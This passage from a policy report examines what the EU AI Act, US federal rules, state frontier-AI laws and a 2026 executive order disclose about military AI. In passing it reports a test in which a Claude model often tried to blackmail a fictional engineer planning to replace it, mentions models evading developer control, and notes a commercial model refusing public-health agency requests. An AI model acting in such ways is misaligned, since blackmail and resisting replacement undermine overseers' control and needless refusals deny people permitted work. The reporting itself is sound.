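A rival might want to read such documentation for a targeting system, because it would describe how a human checks the machine's recommendations. But providers prepare it for regulators, who must keep it confidential, and incident reports also go to regulators. Even without the exclusion, foreign governments could consult only the database.

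Even without the military exclusion, a targeting system would probably not appear in the AI Act's database. The duty to register covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Warfare is not among them, and the Commission can add new uses only within the existing areas. An army's face-recognition system might qualify as biometrics, but software that tracks submarines or sorts missile warnings would not. Legislators would have to repeal the exclusion and add a military category to get such software into the database.

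### The non-public part of the database

The Act covers police and migration systems, but the public cannot see their entries in the EU database. Providers register them in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can open. The entries are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that providers may leave out, including the description of the data the systems use and how they work. Public authorities that use the systems can omit the summaries of their impact assessments.

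Police forces lobbied for this secrecy. Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for "important changes" to the Council's position, including on the mandatory publication of police AI systems. The group had reason to exaggerate its influence, but the final text gives police what the group wanted on publication.

A citizen is better off with a non-public entry than with none, because a supervisor can find the system, demand its documentation and order changes. A foreign government can't see or even count the non-public entries, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

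Critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, has a third arrangement. Providers register those systems with national authorities, outside the EU database.

### Which rules apply now

The exclusion has applied since 2 February 2025, but most of the duties it exempts armies from do not yet apply to anyone. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It also made several changes to Article 2 but did not change paragraph 3, which contains the exclusion.

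The rules that define high-risk systems and require technical documentation now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the eight listed areas. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Older systems generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

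The amendment did not postpone the parts of the Act that cover registration and incident reports, so on paper both duties began on 2 August 2026. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is hard to see how a regulator could enforce either duty before then. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

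### Whether a general-purpose model escapes as well

The Act distinguishes an AI system, a working application, from a model, the component that gives the system most of its abilities. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It is unclear whether Article 2(3) exempts a company from these duties if it sells such a model to a defence ministry.

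The exclusion for military purposes mentions only "AI systems", which suggests that it does not cover AI models. The nearby exclusions for scientific research and for testing before sale both cover "AI systems or AI models". The opening of Article 2 also names general-purpose models separately, so the legislators evidently included models where they wanted to.

A ministry could reply that the opening words of Article 2(3) protect member states' competences from the whole Act, including its rules on models. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model inside it. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, so a military supplier would have to report an incident to an EU institution rather than to an authority of the state it serves. The governments that fought for the exclusion would probably object.

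The dispute matters most for a model that a company builds for one ministry and sells to nobody else. The wording favours applying the duties to it, but a court might well give more weight to the purpose of the exclusion. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively. If the company also sells the model to civilian customers in the EU, it owes the duties because of those sales, even if it has a military contract.

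In either case, a rival would learn little. The documentation describes the model's training, testing and capabilities, but does not list the provider's customers or what they use the model for. Incident reports could reveal more about end use, because every incident happens during a particular task, but they are confidential. If the model runs on a classified network, the provider may not hear about the incident at all.

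### One model sold to a hospital, a border agency and an air force

A hypothetical company sells three products built on the same general-purpose model, once all the postponed rules apply. A public hospital buys one that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A border agency buys one that judges whether travellers are telling the truth, a use covered by "polygraphs or similar tools" in Springlex's copy of the high-risk list. An air force buys one that recommends targets.

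| Customer | Database entry | Technical documentation and incident reports | What a foreign government can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Public, for both the product and the hospital's use of it | Required, for regulators only | The company's name, the product's purpose and the hospital's name |
| Border agency | In the non-public section | Required, for regulators only | Nothing |
| Air force | None | Not required | Nothing |

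The company also publishes its summary of the model's training data, which does not vary by customer. A rival could work out that a capable model exists and that a hospital uses it, but could not tell from the database whether the air force was a customer.

If an intelligence service borrowed the border agency's product to question a suspected spy, the Commission's guidelines would place that use outside the Act, although the product itself would remain covered. The database entry would still describe a tool for border interviews, and even officials with access to the secure section would not learn of the intelligence use.

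If an air force lent its image-analysis software to a rescue service after a flood, the Act would apply to the rescue work. The rescue service would have to check that the software complied, but it would have to register only if its own use was high-risk. The air force would not have to disclose anything about its military use.

The company might also sell a single package to the border agency and the air force and advertise it for both. The whole package would then have to comply with the Act, and its technical documentation would presumably have to describe the military purpose as well as the civilian one. This is the closest the Act comes to putting a military end use on file with a regulator. The file would be confidential, and the company could avoid creating it by selling the air force a separate version.

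### The conflict with the Court of Justice

The strongest legal objection to Article 2(3) relies on two judgments the Court of Justice gave on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British intelligence agencies that collected communications data in bulk from telephone and internet companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required these companies to store data about everyone's communications. The French rules also provided for automated analysis of the data to detect possible terrorists.

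The governments argued that the surveillance fell outside EU law because it concerned national security. The Court disagreed, holding that a state's own activities could fall outside EU privacy law but that the law applied once the state placed duties on private companies. In *Privacy International* it added that a national-security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It still allowed states to order the general storage of data for a limited time when they faced a serious, genuine threat that was present or foreseeable.

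Article 2(3) applies regardless of the type of entity, so it does not make this distinction between states and companies. Vogiatzoglou suggests that it may therefore contradict the Court's case law, which she regards as part of the Union's primary law and so superior to the Act. She also doubts that anyone can apply the exclusion consistently. The Court separates national security from the wider field of public security by how serious and immediate a threat is, but a company putting a product on the market cannot know how serious or immediate future threats will be.

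Defenders of the clause can argue that in 2020 the Court was interpreting privacy laws that already regulated telephone and internet companies. It did not decide that the Union must regulate every company that works for a security service. Legislators may leave a subject out of a new law, and in the AI Act they did so expressly. This argument seems strong, although a court could still read the exclusion narrowly to protect fundamental rights. Citing Article 4(2), as Recital 24 does, is a weak defence on its own because the Court considered the same treaty article in 2020.

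Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data-protection law continues to apply when a security agency uses personal data that private companies collected. That law does not cover systems that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, which would normally include software that tracks submarines or missile launchers. A court victory for the critics could therefore bring some surveillance contractors under the Act but leave the systems that most worry a rival outside it. The 2020 judgments also concerned national security, not military operations, whose exclusion Recital 24 justifies separately.

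Critics of the exclusion have rarely argued that narrowing it would reassure other states. Vogiatzoglou cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and describes a fear that governments will use the exclusion to interfere with human rights, for example at borders. Statewatch worries about discrimination by police and immigration authorities. It comes closest to a foreign point of view when it objects that the Act does not protect people outside the EU, but it means the travellers and refugees whom European systems assess, not their governments.

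## United States: public AI inventories and the separate rules for defence and intelligence

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act, but its federal government has two sets of rules for its own use of AI. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI use cases. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to, but presidential orders, a Pentagon directive and several acts of Congress set rules for them and require them to report some of what they do. The government therefore collects more information about military AI than the public inventories suggest, but most of it goes to the White House and congressional committees.

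### The public inventory

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020. Two years later, Congress made them a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the current rules on civilian AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum also requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, in which AI is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety.

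OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* contains the form that agencies fill in for each use of AI. The agency names the tool, explains what problem it should solve and describes its outputs. It also gives the stage of development, the start date, any outside supplier and the data behind the tool. For a high-impact use already in operation, it must answer further questions about testing, independent review, operator training, fail-safes and appeals. Twenty common office uses, such as summarising long reports or drafting documents, need only a collective entry.

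Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, but FedScoop found that part of the increase came from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman said this was because it had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

The rapid growth of NASA's AI inventory was harmless because rival states don't see NASA as a threat. If a military inventory grew as quickly because someone had redefined "research", an analyst in Beijing could easily mistake the change for a build-up. Published counts of military AI would need stable definitions before a rival could learn much from them.

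Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. About 12% of the 2025 entries carry that label. OMB's rules presume another 110 to be high-impact, but the agencies concluded that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told FedScoop that many agencies had based this conclusion on the "principal basis" test, which she called "extremely narrow". In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list and found that the department had wrongly listed one of them as AI.

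Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. She accepted that the safeguards might be the same, but said the missing detail left her with "a lot less confidence" in the people running the tools. A foreign government would probably react more strongly, since it starts with less trust. A state that published details of its military AI one year and withdrew them the next might look worse than one that had never published any.

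### What agencies may leave out

OMB exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies as whole organisations, whatever they use AI for. An army hospital could use the same note-taking tool as the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the hospital's use would not have to be listed in any public inventory.

Other agencies must leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines this as an information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking related to national security, to command military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The definition also covers systems that are critical to a military or intelligence mission or protected at all times by classification rules. Ordinary payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not count as mission-critical.

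The exemption for national security systems is therefore narrower than the exemption for the Pentagon. If Congress removed the Pentagon's blanket exemption but kept the one for national security systems, the department would have to list its payroll tools and truck-repair scheduling software. Targeting software, submarine tracking, nuclear warning and most offensive cyber tools would stay off the list. Citizens and soldiers might benefit considerably from that reform, but a rival state would gain almost nothing, because the legal definition of a national security system covers nearly all the uses that worry it.

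The exemption for national security systems also affects civilian departments' inventories. The Department of Energy, which maintains American nuclear warheads, reported 340 AI uses in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security contains two intelligence offices, one of them in the Coast Guard. Readers of either department's inventory cannot tell how many uses are missing.

An agency may also keep a use off its public list if disclosing it would break the law or government policy. Agencies usually judge this by the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect properly classified information and some law-enforcement records, among other things. The agency must still report the use to OMB and publish whatever details it safely can. It may not withhold an entry merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

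OMB's guidance requires the Department of Defense, but not the intelligence agencies, to disclose when it waives safeguards for high-impact AI uses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if, for example, it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. If the use itself is secret, the agency must still publish the number of such uses and how many safeguards it has waived for each.

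M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, so these waivers would concern the Pentagon's more ordinary software. But the rule shows that a government can publish a count of secret AI uses without describing them. A similar count of AI tools that recommend targets would give a rival some idea of their scale but not of how they work, though whether this reassured the rival would depend on the count.

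### An inventory entry for Maven

The civilian form already covers much of what a foreign general staff would want to know about a military system. If the Pentagon completed one for the Maven Smart System, the targeting software described earlier, it would have to state under outputs whether the software recommended targets in Iran. It would also have to disclose when the system entered service and whether it had a fail-safe. A separate entry for Claude could settle the dispute over its role.

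The form has no field for the number of people who use a tool, the number of recommendations an officer must review in an hour, or whether someone approves each action. OMB would have to add these fields for the form to address a rival's main worries about targeting software. Even then, a rival could not check the answers.

Disclosing some existing fields would do damage. Foreign spies who knew the supplier would know which company to infiltrate, and a description of the training data might help them corrupt that data. A version of the form for other governments could omit the supplier and training data but keep the purpose, the outputs and the role of human operators. The Pentagon would still object to some entries. For example, a truthful account of a submarine-tracking tool's outputs would show how well the tool works.

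### The limits that the Biden administration published

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI in defence and intelligence. The public framework issued with it banned some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact. Agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact uses, test the systems and keep people in charge of them. They also had to compile yearly inventories of these uses, but only for other officials, so a foreign government could read the rules without learning which systems they applied to.

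Many of the bans protected people from their own government, such as one on using AI to track someone solely for exercising constitutional rights. At least two of the bans would have interested a foreign military. One barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless it had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained staff. The other barred them from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

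The nuclear ban covered warning and advice as well as launch, so it was wider than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima a few weeks later and close to the British and French policies.

A rival could not check whether American agencies obeyed these bans, but publishing the bans made them harder to break. An officer who received an improper order could cite a public rule against it, and a member of Congress could ask about compliance without revealing a secret. Publication therefore gave a foreign government some reason to take the bans seriously, though less than an inspection would have.

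### NSPM-11 and the missing list

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden policy with a national security presidential memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), known as NSPM-11. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. If so, the framework's nuclear ban lasted about 19 months.

This does not show that the Trump administration wants computers to launch nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had stated the same principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the framework was never the principle's only source, and after the Shenzhen summit Trump's treasury secretary spoke in favour of human involvement in military decisions. But NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The episode illustrates Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. A rival that had relied on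 the framework would have lost its assurance because of a change of president, even if nothing had changed in American nuclear command.

NSPM-11 contains no list of banned or high-impact uses. It requires defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They must also ensure that their systems are reliable and "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator who watched a weapon and switched it off after it went wrong might satisfy that definition without approving any of its attacks. A separate provision would stop suppliers from disabling AI that the armed forces depend on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The accountability section, which mainly concerns the rights of Americans, forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

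A foreign reader would probably pay more attention to the memorandum's stated aim of securing "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is close to the outcome that Patell and Guest think could drive a rival to preventive action. The sentence may be ordinary political language for an American audience, but Chinese or Russian officials cannot be sure of that. In this case, the United States' openness about a military aim gives rivals more reason to worry.

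The memorandum leaves most of the detailed rules to later documents:

- **A policy on AI in national security systems**, due by 3 September 2026, from OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from several agencies. It must include "implementation and reporting requirements".
- **A classified annex** on "sensitive national security issues", due on the same day.
- **A revised Directive 3000.09**, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, also due by 3 September.
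- **A joint strategy on AI risk and standard methods for testing AI**, due by 3 October. Senior officials must review the strategy before its publication, and the agencies will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate".

The policy on national security systems could restore some of the framework's requirements. The White House wants it to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian AI, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include a yearly inventory, so the drafters could require a similar list of military uses or decide that one was not appropriate. NSPM-11 does not specify who would receive the reports and does not require the government to publish the policy. It is unclear whether officials have issued either the policy or the annex.

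Rules on nuclear warning, submarine tracking or cyber operations may well be in the classified annex. A secret rule can make other countries safer, for example by stopping an agency from putting an untested model in a warning system, but it cannot reassure a government that does not know it exists.

### What Washington wants to know about other states

The memorandum also shows what the American government wants to know about foreign AI. Section 4(e) orders the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on threatening foreign AI. This covers the technology, "AI applications and uses", and "AI governance and policies". The State Department must then plan how to share the findings with allies.

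Congress has asked for similar information. The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for far more capable AI. The committee must assess how adversaries' AI might develop in technology, operations and military doctrine, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bills. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

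These orders support the view that what a rival uses AI for matters. American officials evidently do not believe they can judge a foreign AI programme from the quality of its models alone. The United States is also asking its spies to find the same kind of information about other countries that it leaves out of its own inventories.

But section 4(e) does not rank uses above technology or policy. Its purpose is also to counter threats, so American analysts would want to know about a Chinese targeting system whether or not it revealed anything about Chinese intentions. Intelligence agencies collect secrets partly because they do not trust what other governments publish. The order is not evidence that they would believe a Chinese inventory of military AI.

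A published list could still make their work easier. Suppose China declared 50 military uses of AI, and American intelligence already knew of ten Chinese military uses from its own sources. If all ten were on the list, analysts would have some reason to believe the other entries. If four were missing, they would know the list was unreliable and might guess what China most wanted to hide. Chinese analysts could test an American list in the same way. States with good intelligence services would benefit most from such declarations, even though they need them least.

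### What Directive 3000.09 tells a foreign reader

The Pentagon has published rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023 and also covers some semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A human does not have to control the weapon by hand. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that the phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, an officer might study an area and decide to release a drone there, and the drone could then operate autonomously.

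Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Two of them and a third official must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for "urgent military need". Some weapons need no senior review, including certain systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision.

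Foreign readers can therefore learn from the directive that American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, who approves them, and how the Pentagon can skip the usual steps in an emergency. The directive does not reveal which weapons have passed the reviews, how many the armed forces own, where they are, or whether a particular American sea drone can fire without permission.

The directive also omits three of the four military uses that matter most to a rival. It excludes cyber capabilities, and it does not regulate software that tracks submarines or assesses missile warnings, because such software is not a weapon. For the same reason, it mostly does not cover software that proposes targets to an officer. The directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's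 push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what the term means, and argues for updating the definitions.

The Pentagon may already have revised its directive on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 requires it to review the directive every year, but it is unclear whether it met the September deadline for the first revision. The Pentagon published both earlier versions, so keeping the new one secret would be a clear break with practice. Foreign governments would then lose one of the few detailed public documents on how any major power approves such weapons.

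### What Congress learns

Since fiscal 2024, Congress has used the yearly defence acts to find out how the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. Until the end of 2029, it must also report to them every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, which is information a rival's intelligence service would want.

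The act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement that the Pentagon notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

Even if an unclassified notice is not published, committee members can discuss it openly, and journalists can request the Pentagon's copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The waiver rule is therefore the American legal requirement most likely to make an individual autonomous weapon known abroad. But it covers only weapons that skipped the normal reviews, so a rival that saw five waivers and none of the ordinary approvals might conclude that the Pentagon usually ignores its own rules.

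The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing its AI and to assess all its "major" systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the Pentagon may leave out systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. For example, a warning tool with 40 operators would not qualify, although its mistakes could be far worse than those of an office assistant with 40,000 users.

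| Information | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI uses | OMB | The inventory entry, unless the agency withholds it |
| Waived safeguards for high-impact AI outside national security systems, including the Pentagon's | OMB | A summary, or only numbers if the use is secret |
| AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 leaves this open | No duty to publish |
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 | Congressional defence committees | The directive, if the Pentagon publishes it |
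| Waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Congressional defence committees | No duty to publish, but the notice is unclassified |
| Lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Congressional defence committees | No duty to publish |

Reports to Congress could reassure a rival indirectly. The Pentagon would find it harder to hide a reckless programme from hostile committee members than from foreigners, and a public dispute in Congress might alert other states to it. But the reports would reassure a rival only if it believed that Congress read them and would object to a reckless programme. Chinese and Russian officials may doubt that, and members of Congress who want the United States to stay ahead might criticise a programme only for moving too slowly.

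### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence bill that includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It makes the phrase somewhat more specific: operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about what it was doing, intervene, and return it to manual control.

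Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use these records to learn why the software had chosen a particular vehicle or building. If American forces hit another country's ship by accident, the United States might show that country part of the record as evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. That government would still have to judge whether the record was genuine, and the Pentagon might refuse to reveal how its targeting software worked, even if doing so could calm a crisis.

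The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A rival that feared an accidental war would learn more from this repository than from almost any list of AI uses. But Liang mentions no duty to publish the records or the repository. Their likely readers are Pentagon officials and perhaps the congressional committees that oversee them. The draft would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

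The draft's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is narrower than the Biden framework because it does not cover warning or advice. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. But because the draft's ban would be law, a president could not rescind it by memorandum, as Trump did with the framework, and repealing it would take a public vote in Congress. For a rival that has to plan beyond the next American election, that durability may matter more than the ban's breadth.

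The House Armed Services Committee's version addresses a different gap, the use of AI to generate target lists or operational plans. Lawmakers worried about this want to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This could bring software like Maven under rules like those that now apply to weapons. Foreign governments would then know more about the procedures American officers follow before acting on a machine's recommendation, though not how often they do so.

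Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to open debate on its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 eight days later. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) attributes the Democratic opposition in both chambers mainly to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions had.

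*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China and might release a final package within days. Until they release the text, it is unclear whether the rules on human judgment, target records and nuclear launch will survive. If both the nuclear ban and the chip restrictions pass, Chinese officials would receive a promise about American nuclear weapons in a law also meant to hold back their own AI industry, and they might reasonably give more weight to the restrictions.

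### The case for speed and secrecy

The Trump administration defends its approach mostly on grounds of speed. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the armed forces' adoption of AI, and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 AI strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its operators intend.

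The need to move quickly is a better argument against long reviews than against disclosure. Filling in an inventory form takes much less time than building a targeting system, and the Pentagon already prepares reports on autonomous weapons for Congress. The memo might also alarm a rival more than secrecy would, because a government that fears an accidental war would learn from it that American forces are prepared to accept AI that does not reliably do what they intend.

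There are stronger arguments for secrecy. It protects methods such as submarine tracking, and it keeps an enemy from learning which systems an army depends on and planning to attack them. A list of many harmless-looking entries could also reveal more than any single entry. If ten offices reported that they depended on the same model from the same company, a foreign service would know where sabotage would do the most damage. These arguments support keeping methods, suppliers and performance secret, but they are weaker for general rules, such as a ban on AI in launch decisions. The United States published rules of that kind in 2024 without revealing how its systems worked.

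Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union object to national-security exemptions on civil-liberties grounds. They argue that the exemptions remove public safeguards from some of the AI uses that most threaten Americans' rights, such as surveillance and watch lists. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, has raised similar concerns. The Senate's draft defence bill is unlikely to satisfy these critics because, as Liang notes, its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several competing Democratic proposals.

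Congress could meet many of these objections by giving independent inspectors with security clearances access to the secret systems. The inspectors could examine a watch list, find people the software had wrongly flagged, and order corrections without publishing how the software worked. This would help people on the list, but a foreign government would learn only that such inspectors existed, unless they could also publish their findings.

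## AI companies: what they may say about government use of their models

AI companies know some of what governments leave out of their published lists, such as which agencies have bought a model and on what terms. California and New York have each passed a transparency law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Neither state's disclosure rules require a company to name its military customers, and neither do the EU's rules for model providers. Much of what the public knows about military use of Anthropic's models came out in 2026 because of a contract dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

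### What California and New York make developers publish

Both laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and explain how much outside testers were involved.

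California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's wording.

A developer can describe a model's intended uses in broad terms, such as coding or research, without identifying the users. The words "generally applicable" also seem to exclude special terms for a single customer. If a company forbids ordinary customers to use its model for hacking but lets an army do so, it apparently has to publish only the rule for ordinary customers.

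A model built for an army may still need its own transparency report, because both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with no exception for government customers. The company could redact text where necessary to protect American national security, public safety, its cybersecurity or its trade secrets. It would have to describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A rival might learn from that description that a military version existed, but probably not what it was for.

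Both laws contain another exemption in their definitions of catastrophic risk. The term covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and unsupervised conduct that would count as murder if a human did it. A foreign general staff would want to know about these dangers, but the definitions exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore does not have to assess what might go wrong when the Pentagon uses its model lawfully.

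### What only officials see

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In New York they will have 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The public cannot obtain these reports under either state's public-records law. Officials in each state must prepare a yearly summary for the governor and legislators, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

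Some military accidents might fall under this duty, such as a drone running on a frontier model that escaped its operators' control and killed someone. Both laws list "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as an incident. The exclusion for lawful federal activity is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which this category does not use, so the developer would apparently have to report the accident if it learned of it. The report would go to state officials, who could share it with the federal government but would not publish it.

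Large developers must also send officials regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control. They are also confidential and need not reveal how fast AI research is advancing, so they do not fully address the fear that this research could speed up out of sight.

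Congress does not appear to have overridden either law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the two states in March as leading American regulation in the absence of federal legislation. An executive order of December 2025, covered in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. A draft federal bill on transparency and testing was still under discussion in July 2026. Both states can accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting, and a developer that chose this route might not have to tell the state about an incident.

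### A public model and its classified counterpart

Developers usually publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it and how it behaved. Both state laws accept a system card as a transparency report. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 100 pages long. It covers tests related to biological weapons and hacking, and an experiment in which Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it.

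By then the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, models Anthropic built for national-security customers. The best public account of these models is a court ruling from the later dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

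By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic could enforce this only as a term of the contract, because it could not technically block a forbidden use or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

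The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The court described the testing but gave no results, and the commercial system card may not be a reliable guide to them. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency. A model for intelligence officers presumably refuses less, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

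Even a full system card for Claude Gov would not show whether an American agency had used the model to attack a rival's power grid.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has its own arrangement for learning about new models under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires several agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

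The order also calls for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and officials can choose those partners together. The public release may come later, so the government may have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. The order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement.

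Ten days later the government made the arrangement look less voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed both models from public access. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

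Officials finished the framework in early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the White House does not plan to publish it and that the framework places no restrictions on open models after their release. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Earlier agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government's standards institute access to new models, did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

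### What a foreign government can infer from the framework

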